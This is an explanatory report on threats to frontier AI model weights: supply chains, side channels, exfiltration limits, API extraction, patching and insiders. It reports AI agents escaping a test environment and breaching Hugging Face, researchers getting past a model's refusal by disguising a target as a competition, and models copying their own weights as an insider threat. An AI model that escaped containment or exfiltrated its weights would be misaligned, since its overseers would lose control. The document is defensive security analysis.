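Mini Shai-Hulud was an attack on many organisations, so it is weak evidence about what a thief looking for weights would do. It does show that attackers can use this route to reach the machines of people who work on a lab's code. A mass attack tends to attract attention within days, but a more patient attacker might have taken the same credentials and used them quietly.

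A lab can limit the damage by keeping such packages away from the machines that hold the weights. It can also check packages before use and install only from its own reviewed copies. RAND calls for a strict list of permitted applications at SL4. This would stop most unexpected programs, but not a permitted program from a careless supplier.

### Side channels

A side channel leaks secret information through the physical effects of computing, such as timing or power use, and attackers can exploit some side channels using only software. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, let one program infer another program's data from traces the processor left when it ran instructions early. According to RAND, researchers have repeatedly found similar flaws since.

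Side channels are usually slow, so they are much better suited to stealing small secrets than weights. At one bit per second, an attacker would get a 256-bit encryption key, a common size, in a little over four minutes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 TB, contain 16 trillion bits and would take about 500,000 years.

The realistic danger is therefore that an attacker uses a side channel to get the key and copies the encrypted weights by some other route. RAND's experts gave even the most capable states only a 40% to 60% chance of succeeding with side channels, though their opinions differed widely. At SL5, RAND recommends adding noise and delays, and making the model take the same time over every calculation so that its timing reveals nothing. Shielding a room helps against signals that travel through the air, but not against a program running on the same processor.

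### Protecting the weights while the model runs

A lab can encrypt the weights on its disks and on the connections between its machines, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. But a model works by multiplying its weights by other numbers, and it cannot do this at a practical speed while the weights are encrypted. The server therefore has to decrypt them into its memory, where they stay for as long as the model is running, which for a popular model is all day.

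Anyone who controls the server's operating system can normally read its memory. So, in many cases, can an administrator at the cloud company that owns the machine. Confidential computing is meant to keep both of them out:

1. The processor sets aside a private area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that stays inside the chip.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the code in that area, and signs the fingerprint with another key that the manufacturer built in.
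3. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the programs that the lab has approved.
4. If they match, the service releases the key to the weights, and the program decrypts them inside the private area.

An attacker who has taken over the operating system then sees only encrypted memory. If he replaces the program that runs the model with one that copies the weights, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key.

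Confidential computing still depends on the approved program being secure. If a flaw makes that program send out the contents of its memory, the chip will not stop it. The chip also will not stop an employee who persuades colleagues to approve a harmful program. An attacker may also be able to use a side channel or attack the chip directly. RAND gave top-priority state operations a 40% to 60% chance of getting through protected hardware.

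RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, but they thought it was not ready for production use. Frontier models mostly run on graphics processors and similar chips, and confidential computing became possible on graphics processors only in 2023, according to elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The post also points out that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre the lab uses. A lab therefore gains little from confidential computing at most of its sites if it runs an unprotected copy at another.

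By 2026 confidential computing had moved beyond the research stage, but it is unclear how much of any frontier lab's computing uses it. Anthropic has published a white paper with design principles for running models confidentially, to protect both customers' data and the weights. Publishing design principles does not show that a lab has put them into use, and a lab that uses confidential computing to protect its customers' data may not have set it up to protect the weights from its own staff.

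### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief even after he has reached the weights. Sending out 2 TB would take 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, and over six years at 10 kilobytes per second.

The thief can improve his chances by first rounding the weights to half a byte per parameter, which leaves only 0.5 TB to move and cuts the transfer from 23 days to fewer than six.

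The lab cannot set the limit lower than its own work requires. Suppose one group of servers sends 50 tokens a second to each of 100 people. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 20 kilobytes of text per second, and sending 2 TB at that rate would take more than three years. But a large service might have 100 such groups, and a thief who controlled all of them could send a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in about 12 days.

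A thief who used all the permitted traffic would have to block every customer's answers, which somebody would notice. If he used only a tenth of it, the theft would take about four months. The traffic limit gives the lab time to discover him, so it is much less useful if nobody is looking.

Limits on transfer speed are harder to use in research clusters, where engineers may need to move whole saved versions of a model between data centres. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would mean that the lab, like a thief, needed 23 days to move a 2 TB file. The lab can allow fast transfers between approved sites and slow ones to everywhere else, but then each approved site has to be equally secure.

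RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since a server that only sends text to customers needs far less outgoing bandwidth than a research cluster or a model that produces video.

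Anthropic has adopted the idea. In May 2025, when it introduced its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store its weights. It said it expected to lower these limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for Anthropic's models.

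The limit also has to keep working when an attacker controls the software. An attacker may be able to switch off a limit enforced by an ordinary program, which is why RAND asks for limits built into hardware at SL4. Such limits don't protect a lab's research methods, because a few pages of text would get through even the slowest connection in a second or two.

### Copying through the API

An attacker who works only from the model's answers, without touching the files, has two quite different ways to copy it.

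Model extraction recovers actual weights. In the best-known result, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

They used a regularity in how language models choose words. In its last step, a model takes a list of internal numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a large table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

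scores = *W* × *x*

If *x* contains 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each answer comes with 50,000 scores. But those scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, because they are all computed from the same 1,024 numbers. An attacker who collects the scores from a few thousand answers can work out the number of independent ways, which equals the model's width. He can then reconstruct *W*, except that he does not know in which order or combination the model uses the internal numbers.

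That layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and an internal width of 16,000, it would have 3.2 billion parameters, or about 0.3% of a trillion-parameter model. The method does not extend to the other layers. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, because the attack depended on detailed scores that customers could obtain.

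Distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights. The attacker trains his own model on the target model's answers, so he needs a model to start from and enough computing power to train it. His copy may be good only at the kinds of task he asked about.

Limits on outgoing data do little here. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 GB of text, a five-hundredth of the 2 TB file, and all of it looks like normal traffic. A lab instead has to limit how much each customer can ask, and it has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. RAND points out that an attacker with an employee's login might be able to reset those limits, so account security matters too.

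### AI systems that find flaws

In its 2024 table, RAND marked seven attack vectors whose nature could change very rapidly, including all five in its AI-specific category. It did not mark zero-days, but two years later AI systems were finding and exploiting them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents that the company was testing in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a third-party program for storing software files, and escaped from their test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had found and used another flaw in Artifactory some weeks earlier.

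Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the Wall Street Journal that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such bugs, but that AI agents are now giving less skilled people the same ability (*Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, in Mint). AI developers try to restrict this use of their models to approved security specialists. But criminals sell access to those specialists' accounts for as little as $800, according to the security firm ThreatDown.

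### The break-in at OpenAI

Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, used this new ability against OpenAI in July 2026. They took over several employees' accounts and reached OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours, according to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

They started with OpenAI's public help forum, which ran on outside software called Discourse and let people log in with their OpenAI accounts. On 23 July they noticed that the forum passed certain uploaded pictures to a small piece of software called libheif. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to inspect it. The model found that a specially made picture could make libheif write beyond the memory reserved for it. This kind of flaw can let an attacker run his own commands on the server.

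Turning the flaw into a reliable attack was harder. Modern systems shuffle the positions of programs in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where to write, and Opus 4.8 succeeded only with this protection switched off. On the evening of 24 July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which produced a working attack on a Mac within three hours and one on the forum software by the next morning. Opus 5 refused to write attacks on remote systems, so the researchers disguised their own test forum as a hacking competition.

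The forum held its users' login tokens, and those tokens also worked on ChatGPT and Codex. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's code on GitHub. To prove that they had got in, the researchers told Codex to propose a harmless change to a file in the main internal repository. They then stopped.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report. It said it had narrowed the permissions on the forum's login tokens and cancelled the affected ones. It paid Hacktron $6,500 for finding the weakness on OpenAI's side, but said its reward programme had explicitly excluded testing against the forum.

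Hacktron says it demonstrated its access without reading any internal code, but OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not contain its model weights, according to a report carried by The Indian Express. So Hacktron's researchers got close to valuable research methods, but they would have needed at least one more step to reach the weights, and nobody has shown publicly how hard that step would have been.

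They also did not need a true zero-day. According to Hacktron, libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the year before without marking the change as a security fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked the story against the official notices and found that the flaw had been public since May. Either way, Debian, the forum's version of Linux, did not yet have the fix.

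For this reason, *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) calls the break-in a failure of supply chain and identity security. Trent points out that people chose the target and that OpenAI's login system let them get from the forum to the code. He is right that tighter restrictions on tokens would have confined the attack to the forum, however good the AI model was. But the AI model did matter for the first half of the attack, because the older one had failed at the same task over several sessions.

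Hacktron also attacked several other companies, including Slack and Meta, through the same library, and spent less than $3,000 on AI use over two months. That is less than the lowest price RAND gives for a single zero-day, but it excludes the pay of three skilled researchers, and the flaw was already known. Adapting the attack to each new company usually took a day or two. Hacktron says it knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed, even though Hacktron's pictures repeatedly crashed the others' software. Hacktron sells security services, so it has an interest in making the danger look large, but its account of the OpenAI break-in mostly agrees with OpenAI's.

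These results suggest that RAND's 2024 scores for professionals with limited resources (OC2) are now too low. RAND gave them a 20% to 40% chance of success with individual zero-days, and the same chance with known flaws that lack a complete patch. Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws before attackers do. After the two break-ins, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, and they found and fixed "a number of serious issues", according to its president, Greg Brockman.

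Even after a flaw is found, however, a fix can take weeks to reach users. Discourse had a fix ready two days after Hacktron reported the flaw to it, but Debian did not publish its update until 8 August, two weeks after Opus 5 had written a working attack overnight.

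## How do everyday procedures expose the weights?

Technology that works as its makers intended can still let a thief in because of how the lab uses it. The lab has to install the fixes that vendors publish, and it has to manage settings, passwords, copies and permissions.

### Late patches

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. According to RAND, attackers often exploit flaws in remote-access software, including Fortinet's, within days of a patch. Others use much older flaws. The SamSam ransomware, which criminals used between 2015 and 2018, relied on flaws identified in 2010 to 2012 and had reportedly earned its makers $5.9 million by 2018.

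Before a lab can install a patch, someone has to notice that the lab uses the affected program. This is hard when the program is built into another one, as libheif was in OpenAI's forum. Staff then have to test the patch, install it and often restart the machine. Doing this on servers in the middle of a training run can waste time on thousands of expensive chips, so staff are most tempted to delay patching some of the machines that hold the weights.

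If a lab has 5,000 laptops and patches 98% of them within a week, 100 are still unpatched, and an attacker who can write to every employee needs to compromise only one of them.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a 2026 search for flaws in the company's own systems, in which more than 250 people took part. They had to map the systems, gather existing reports of flaws into one list and work out which team was responsible for each. On the first day they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. Since these could be fixed in a day, they had probably stayed open because nobody had dealt with them, not because they were hard to fix, although OpenAI does not say how old they were.

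Later checks found that some fixes engineers had accepted into the code were not yet running on all the machines. This admission is more believable because it appears in an article promoting OpenAI's own security tools. RAND's first three security levels call for increasingly frequent updates, and each requires the lab to check that its machines have installed them.

### Wrong settings and exposed passwords

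A setting that is too loose can stay wrong for years because it causes no complaints, whereas people notice one that is too strict within the hour because they cannot do their work.

RAND reports that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data through an access token that covered more files than intended. The files included backups of employees' workstations, with passwords and keys, and more than 30,000 internal messages. The weights of 19 models with a trillion parameters each would take up about as much space. Limiting traffic from the servers that run the model would not prevent such a loss, because a cloud storage service is built to send large files to anyone with a valid token.

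Passwords and keys also end up in code, for example when a programmer types one in for a test and forgets to remove it. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved on GitHub contain a secret of this kind. At that rate, a codebase with 200,000 saved changes would contain about 1,100 secrets, though the rate in a lab's private code may be higher or lower. Deleting a key from the current version does not help much because the system keeps all earlier versions, so somebody has to cancel the key itself.

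AI makes these mistakes easier to exploit. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman writes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by combining unknown flaws with login details that had leaked online. He also asked one of OpenAI's models to check his simple personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including a missing setting that would have stopped others from forging emails in his name. Brockman thinks many of the issues were probably harmless on their own. The story is also partly an advertisement. But outsiders can check a lab's publicly visible settings in much the same way, and a lab has far more of them.

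### Copies that nobody tracks

A training run that saves its state every six hours for 90 days produces 360 checkpoints. At 2 TB or more each, they take up at least 720 TB. RAND is concerned about copies the security team never knew about and copies everyone has forgotten, such as one a researcher meant to keep only for a while.

The people who make such copies usually mean no harm. RAND mentions a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee who kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on his laptop, which was later stolen. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

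The remedy is a single inventory of where each copy is, who is responsible for it, why it exists and when to delete it. Finding copies that are missing from the inventory is harder than writing it. A lab can calculate a fingerprint of each weights file (a short number that depends on the whole content) and search its storage for files with the same fingerprint. But fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights to save space changes the fingerprint, so the lab also has to search for any very large file and log every program that reads the weights.

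Labs also need to check that deleted weights are gone, since companies have repeatedly thrown away hard drives with readable data on them. If a lab encrypts every copy, it can instead destroy the key, which makes all the copies encrypted with it useless at once. This works only if nobody has made an unencrypted copy.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Both leaks began with copies that the developer had deliberately shared.

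In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied and accepted a licence for non-commercial research. Successful applicants received the files themselves. The licence did not allow them to pass the files on, but nothing technical prevented it. About a week later somebody posted a link to a complete copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anybody could then download it.

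Mistral, a French AI company, gave a model to a few customers before making it generally available. In January 2024 a copy appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an over-enthusiastic employee of one of these customers had leaked it. The press reported that the model performed close to GPT-4's level, though Mensch described it as old. The leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace where a copy came from. A watermark may discourage a leaker who knows about it, but it can't undo a leak.

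In both cases the main protection was a promise, and that protection weakens as more people hold the files. If 1,000 people hold them and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Meta could have kept the files and let researchers send questions to the model, but then the researchers could not have studied the weights directly, which was much of the reason for sharing them.

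These cases are old, and frontier developers that sell access to their strongest models no longer rely on a licence to protect those models. Copies held by others are still a problem, as the customers of Fireworks AI found in 2026.

### Access that nobody withdraws

Employees who need access keep asking until they get it, but hardly anyone asks to have access removed. Brockman lists "forgotten permissions" among the old weaknesses that AI makes easier to find and exploit.

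If access to the weights expires automatically, nobody has to remember to withdraw it. Suppose that each month 20 different engineers need to work with the full weights for two weeks. If nobody withdraws their access, 240 people have it after a year. If each person's access expires after two weeks, only about ten people have it at any moment. However, anyone whose work takes longer has to ask again, and if renewing takes one click, people will probably renew out of habit.

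Emergency accounts are a harder case because they are meant to get past the normal checks. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give a few people "break glass" access to sensitive information, such as all the encryption keys. These people include some who run the systems and legal staff who need the access to comply with official demands. RAND is particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many defences at once and some of the people who have it know little about technology.

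An attacker can also create the emergency by disrupting an important service. In RAND's example, he hopes that staff hurrying to repair it will connect a debugging device to a network they normally keep isolated. At SL5, RAND would forbid this even during a critical failure, and would also eliminate alternative ways of recovering keys. That removes another route to the keys for an attacker, but a lab that loses its only key then loses everything encrypted with it. A less strict option is to keep emergency access but have it expire within hours and alert several people whenever someone uses it.

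### The LastPass breach

LastPass sells a password manager, a program that keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault". In 2022 an intruder copied the backup of its customer database. The intruder obtained personal data on about 1.6 million customers in the UK alone, according to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company £1,228,283.

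The backup was in Amazon's cloud storage (AWS). Reading it took three secrets: an access key for the storage, a backup key, and a further key to decrypt the backup key. LastPass kept the encrypted backup key with its source code. Only four senior engineers had the key that decrypted it, which they stored in their own work vaults. For a company of its size this was a careful arrangement, and the theft got through it in six stages:

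| Date in 2022 | What happened | Where a procedure failed |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 August | The intruder took over a developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, which gave him the encrypted backup key | The code also contained unencrypted company passwords. Nobody knows how he got into the laptop |
| 12 August | He took over a senior engineer's home computer through a known flaw in Plex, a media program | LastPass let the engineer open his work vault from a computer that the company did not manage |
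| 12 August | He recorded the engineer's master password and used a stolen cookie to get past the second login check | LastPass let staff open their work and private vaults with one password. The cookie was a technical weakness |
| 16 to 18 August | LastPass replaced its AWS access keys, having started with the unencrypted passwords in the stolen code | It trusted that the backup key was still safely encrypted, and did not know about the engineer's vault |
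| 19 August to 22 September | The intruder exported the contents of the vault and copied the backup | LastPass did not notice |
| 15 October | AWS raised an alert about unusual activity | The alert went to an outdated mailing list, and the security team learned of it 18 days later |

The ICO refers to a single intruder but has no proof that there was only one. TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*, which draws on LastPass's statements, says the attacker targeted one of the four engineers with access to the keys. If so, the attacker did not find the home computer by chance.

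RAND lists the breach as an example of attackers exploiting an unpatched flaw, and a fix for Plex had been available for more than two years. But LastPass could not have installed that fix through its normal patching, because the computer belonged to the engineer. LastPass's mistake was letting him open the work vault on it. Employees needed a company laptop and a second login check to reach the internal network from outside, but the vault, which held the keys to the backup, opened in a browser on any computer. During this period LastPass held a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, which includes a control on the devices that staff use.

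The three secrets were also not fully independent, because two of them, the access key and the key that decrypted the backup key, were in the same vault. This is probably why changing the access keys did not help, since the intruder exported the vault's contents two days after LastPass finished replacing them.

The ICO based its fine on the use of personal devices and the shared password, but concedes that changing these practices might not have prevented the theft. The first laptop belonged to the company, and even with separate passwords, the intruder could have waited for the engineer to type the one for his work vault. The wait would have given LastPass more time to notice the intrusion.

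The copying had ended 23 days before AWS raised the alert, so the late alert did not cause the loss. A similar delay could do much more harm at a lab that relies on slow outgoing connections, because a thief who needs 12 days to send out 2 TB would finish before the security team learned of the theft.

In announcing the fine, however, the ICO (2025) said it had found no evidence that the intruder could decrypt customers' stored passwords. LastPass never has the master passwords that unlock them, so the intruder could not steal those from the company. A lab cannot protect its weights this way, because it has to decrypt them to run the model.

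### Changes to internal tools

Labs write many of their own tools and keep changing them, and a change can undo an existing protection. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, according to The Indian Express. These included sandboxes, the closed-off environments where researchers test new models. Employees often adapted the tools to their own work, and OpenAI did not always test the changes for security problems.

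OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. This fits the claim that it did not do so before, which the company has not confirmed. The statement leaves open whether every change to a tool leads to a review. If a lab inspects a sandbox only once a year, in January, and a researcher connects it to the internet in February to download a file, the lab's inspections will miss the connection for 11 months.

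It is uncertain whether better reviews would have stopped the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's program. A review of employees' own changes would probably not have found that flaw, but a reviewer might have asked whether the test environment needed a connection to the program.

### Rules enforced by code

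At SL3, RAND asks labs to enforce their security policies "through code rather than manual compliance". For example, a lab can set its network to block any laptop that lacks a patch, instead of reminding employees to install it. The storage system can reject requests to copy weights to machines not in the inventory, and permissions can expire automatically. Brockman recommends automatically checking each code change, before it takes effect, for exposed passwords and for wider access to important systems.

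Having a program enforce a rule turns a procedural problem into a technical one. If an unpatched laptop still gets onto the network, the cause is a technical fault rather than the owner's forgetfulness. Either the program that should have refused the laptop has a flaw, or the laptop used a connection the program does not control, and an engineer has to fix it. The lab benefits because it can test one program far more thoroughly than it can supervise thousands of people. But a mistake in that program affects everybody at once, and an attacker who finds it can get past the rule repeatedly.

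LastPass had examples of both. Its cloud permissions revealed the intruder on 11 August, when he used the developer's account for something it was not allowed to do. The second login check was also enforced by code, but it accepted a stolen cookie. When AWS raised another alert in October, the software worked but the company's mailing list failed.

Somebody also has to write the rule correctly. When Microsoft exposed its 38 TB, the storage service enforced the token's permissions, but those permissions were wrong. Automatic checks also take up people's time when they produce many useless warnings. In OpenAI's search for flaws, 37% of the findings were duplicates, and the company could reproduce only 19.5% of findings on a running system. It has since automated much of the sorting, but engineers are likely to start ignoring warnings if most of them are useless.

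Such rules can take a long time to introduce in a working company. LastPass began to enforce separate work and private vaults in May 2023, nine months after the breach, and did not finish giving all its employees company-owned mobile devices until the end of 2024. RAND's planning estimate of six to 12 months for SL3 looks optimistic by comparison, although LastPass was also separating from its sister company at the time.

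A lab can also use software to test whether its rules hold. At SL4, RAND calls for regular automated attempts to get the weights out. Many secret government networks already run similar tests to check that they have no link to the internet, yet one expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. Their operators take isolation more seriously than most companies ever have to, so a lab that has never run this kind of test has little reason to believe that its own network is closed.

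## How much of the risk comes from people with legitimate access?

An employee whose job includes read access to the full weights can follow every rule on patches and passwords and still take a copy. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible spying is but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Nobody has published a credible figure for insiders' share of that risk. The share would be hard to define because many thefts need both an outsider who wants the weights and an insider who can reach them.

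*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the danger from insiders into means, motive and opportunity. A lab has little influence over its employees' motives and can rarely observe them, but it determines what opportunities they have when it grants them access.

### Recruiting, threatening and planting employees

RAND's catalogue includes five "human intelligence" attack vectors, which work by influencing people. In the first, an outsider pays or persuades an employee to help, or finds one who is already angry or disillusioned. Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, claimed he did it purely for money. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to US policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba within the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

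Employees can help a spy without knowing it. RAND points out that a spy can pose as anybody and invent a purpose that the employee already supports. An employee who thinks the lab is too secretive might hear from a supposed campaigner for openness, and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear about a plan to slow it down. A bribe can look like an honest fee, such as payment for trying out a new product. The false identity also protects the spy, because an employee who reports the approach can describe only the invented person.

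The second vector is extortion. Even minor criminals can find out where someone lives, and a state can threaten relatives in its own territory. An attacker can also create leverage. For example, he might offer an employee $1,000 to copy one unimportant-looking file, then explain how serious this was and threaten to report the employee unless he copies more. The employee can escape by confessing, but he probably won't if he expects the lab to fire him. Delaney and colleagues therefore want labs to tell regulators whether employees who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially.

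In the third vector, the attacker trains someone who then applies for a job at the lab. This is expensive, but companies tend to look for similar qualities in candidates, so a state can use an agent it trained long before it took an interest in that lab. RAND's examples include Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer who received a four-year prison sentence for stealing trade secrets. Her case is weak evidence that states plant candidates, since an employee who steals for another country may have joined the company honestly.

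A cruder method is better documented. According to *AI Security Priorities*, North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs at US companies using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some run "laptop farms", computers through which they reach their employers' systems. A lab could catch many such applicants by meeting them in person and checking their documents, but these checks would not expose a well-trained agent who applies under his own name.

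### Pressure on the company

In the fourth vector, an attacker works through the lab's management by gaining financial or legal leverage over the company, for example by investing in it. RAND describes an investor who promotes a partnership with another institution, which then gets legitimate access to the lab's systems. The lab's leaders may never realise what the partnership was for. The US Justice Department has accused Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, of using legitimate business with US companies to steal their trade secrets.

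In the fifth vector, some or all of the leaders knowingly provide access, perhaps for money and usually in secret. RAND's only example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with the courts' permission. It shows that a government can make companies open their systems to it, which is quite different from leaders selling a model to a spy.

Ordinary security staff can do little about either of these vectors, because they report to the people who make the decisions. RAND recommends forbidding all third-party access to the weights at SL4. It also recommends giving every employee clear instructions for reporting suspicious access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

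### Stolen logins

A computer system checks only the account, so it can't distinguish an engineer from an outsider using that engineer's stolen login, as the intruder at LastPass did. Such a theft can be classed as external because an outsider committed it, or as internal because it depended on an insider's access.

An employee who steals weights already knows where they are and may know what the lab monitors, while an outsider has to find out. A second login check can stop the outsider but not the employee. The threat of prison is more likely to deter an employee who lives near the office than a hacker in a country that will not extradite him.

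Fewer permissions, restricted interfaces and alerts about unusual activity work against both insiders and attackers who pose as them. RAND makes this point about the measures against insiders at its Security Level 3 (SL3). It advises labs to give outside testers real employee logins and see how far they get.

Labs' own AI models also often have access to training systems, code and sometimes weights, according to Delaney and colleagues. They count a model that tries to copy its own weights as a separate threat, while the EU's code of practice places this under insider threats. An AI agent that works with an engineer's permissions can reach whatever the engineer can, so a lab gains little by narrowing its employees' access if it gives its agents wide access.

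Insiders probably account for a larger share of the risk before a model is released than after. Anthropic's employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During that time, an attacker could not have reached the model through a customer's account, and fewer servers would have needed a copy of the weights.

### Linwei Ding at Google

In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), investigators believed he began in 2021, shortly after a Chinese AI startup offered to make him its chief technology officer.

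*AI Security Priorities* describes the conviction of an engineer, formerly at Google, who took AI trade secrets running to thousands of pages in order to benefit China. They included designs for Google's own hardware and software for training advanced models. The paper does not name him, but the case matches Ding's. Neither account mentions model weights.

Documents are much smaller than model weights. If he took 5,000 pages with 3,000 characters of plain text on each, they came to about 15 megabytes, plus any drawings. The case is therefore good evidence that an employee can steal valuable secrets from a large technology company, but much weaker evidence that he could have stolen weights from a lab that limits outgoing data.

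At least two years passed between the first thefts and the charges, although Google or the investigators may have noticed something earlier. Any of the four kinds of weakness can keep such a theft hidden:

- **Administrative:** managers give an employee access to files that his job does not require.
- **Procedural:** the system records the copying but nobody examines the records, or nobody asks staff about jobs they have accepted elsewhere.
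- **Technical:** the monitoring software cannot distinguish the copying from normal work.
- **Physical:** the employee can carry papers or a drive out of the building without anybody checking.

Axios reported in early 2024 that Google and Microsoft had invested in programmes against espionage for years. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that some smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". He recommended that AI developers begin by listing their proprietary data and who has access to it, which costs little. The leading labs have since become much larger and more aware of the problem.

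### How many people need access?

RAND's experts disagreed especially about how many people a lab should authorise to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the lab cuts the number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others said this was unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

The first group is right that the risk grows with the number of people who have access, as it did with the shared copies of LLaMA. If each authorised person has a one-in-2,000 chance per year of helping a thief, the yearly chance that at least one of them does is 18% with 400 people and 1% with 20. A spy also looks for people with debts or a grievance, and is more likely to find one in a larger group.

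Limiting access to a small group makes its members easier to identify and each of them worth more effort to an attacker, which is presumably why RAND wants SL5 labs to provide personal protection for people who handle sensitive material. If only 20 people can carry out tasks that need the weights, their colleagues have to wait for them. RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings, give the user full access to the weights. A lab would have to replace this software or confine it to a few people.

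RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a separate limit for each kind of access:

| Kind of access | What a person can do | Limit at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited output | Run any program on the weights, but take out only a small amount of data | 100 people |
| Isolated network | Read the weights freely on a computer with no outside connection | 50 people |
| Copying | Make authorised copies of the full weights | 20 people |

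If nobody belongs to more than one group, 170 people have some form of special access, far more than the low tens, but only 20 can make copies. The experts may have disagreed less than they seemed to, because a limit of 20 is much easier to accept for copying than for all research on the model.

### Working on weights without being able to take them

RAND describes three kinds of interface that let people use model weights while making the weights hard to steal. The first offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. For fine-tuning, one function can take an input and return the results of the model's last layer, and another can take a correction to those results and return the matching correction to the input. With these two functions, a researcher can do a good deal without reading the weights.

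Choosing safe functions takes care. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time is unsafe, because a program can call it a trillion times. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through a function that lets him define how to score the model's errors.

The second interface lets a researcher run any program on a secure server but limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests a monthly quota, for example 1 GB. This is plenty for someone who reads the results, since people take in at most about 100 bits per second. A thief using one quota would need almost 42 years to remove a trillion-parameter model, even if its weights were rounded to shrink the copy to 500 GB.

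An attacker who controls the accounts of all 100 people in the table's first row, however, needs only five months. RAND also mentions limiting the number of accounts with quotas to 50, which would extend this to ten months. A stricter example from RAND caps total output per year at 1% of the size of the weights. For a 2 TB model that is 20 GB, or 200 MB a year for each of 100 researchers. A lab therefore has to choose between generous quotas and good protection against an attacker who controls many accounts, unless it can detect the attacker within a few months.

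For work that fits neither interface, the lab can put a computer with no network connection in a closed room. Engineers may run whatever they like there, as long as no storage device enters or leaves. This relies on people being unable to memorise or write down more than a tiny part of the weights. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, though it costs more and is hard to provide for many people.

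All three interfaces shift some trust from the people who use the weights to the people who maintain the interface. An engineer who can edit an interface's code could add a function that sends out the weights, so RAND treats changes to that code as just as sensitive as access to the weights.

### Approval by two people

At SL3, at least two people must approve each change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve making a full copy of the weights, and each approval covers a fixed number of copies. These rules mean that a spy has to recruit a second person without making that person suspicious.

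Labs are safer if engineers cannot choose who reviews their changes. Suppose 20 people at a lab may approve changes, and two of them work for a thief. If one can send a harmful change to the other, requiring a second person's approval does not stop them. If software instead picks the reviewer at random from the other 19, the chance of it picking the accomplice is about 5%, and otherwise an honest colleague sees the change.

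An outsider with two stolen accounts can propose a change from one and approve it from the other while both owners are asleep. At SL4, RAND therefore requires a delay, such as 24 hours, before a change to the interface's code takes effect, so that several people have time to see it. The lab also has to remove any way around the rule, such as a command that forces a change through or a tool that opens the files directly.

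Restricted interfaces and double approval make it less dangerous to authorise more people, but they do not settle the dispute. How much they slow work depends on how often people need something unusual. A one-day delay hardly matters to a lab that rarely changes its interface, but researchers who invent new kinds of experiment every week will keep asking for exceptions.

### Noticing an insider

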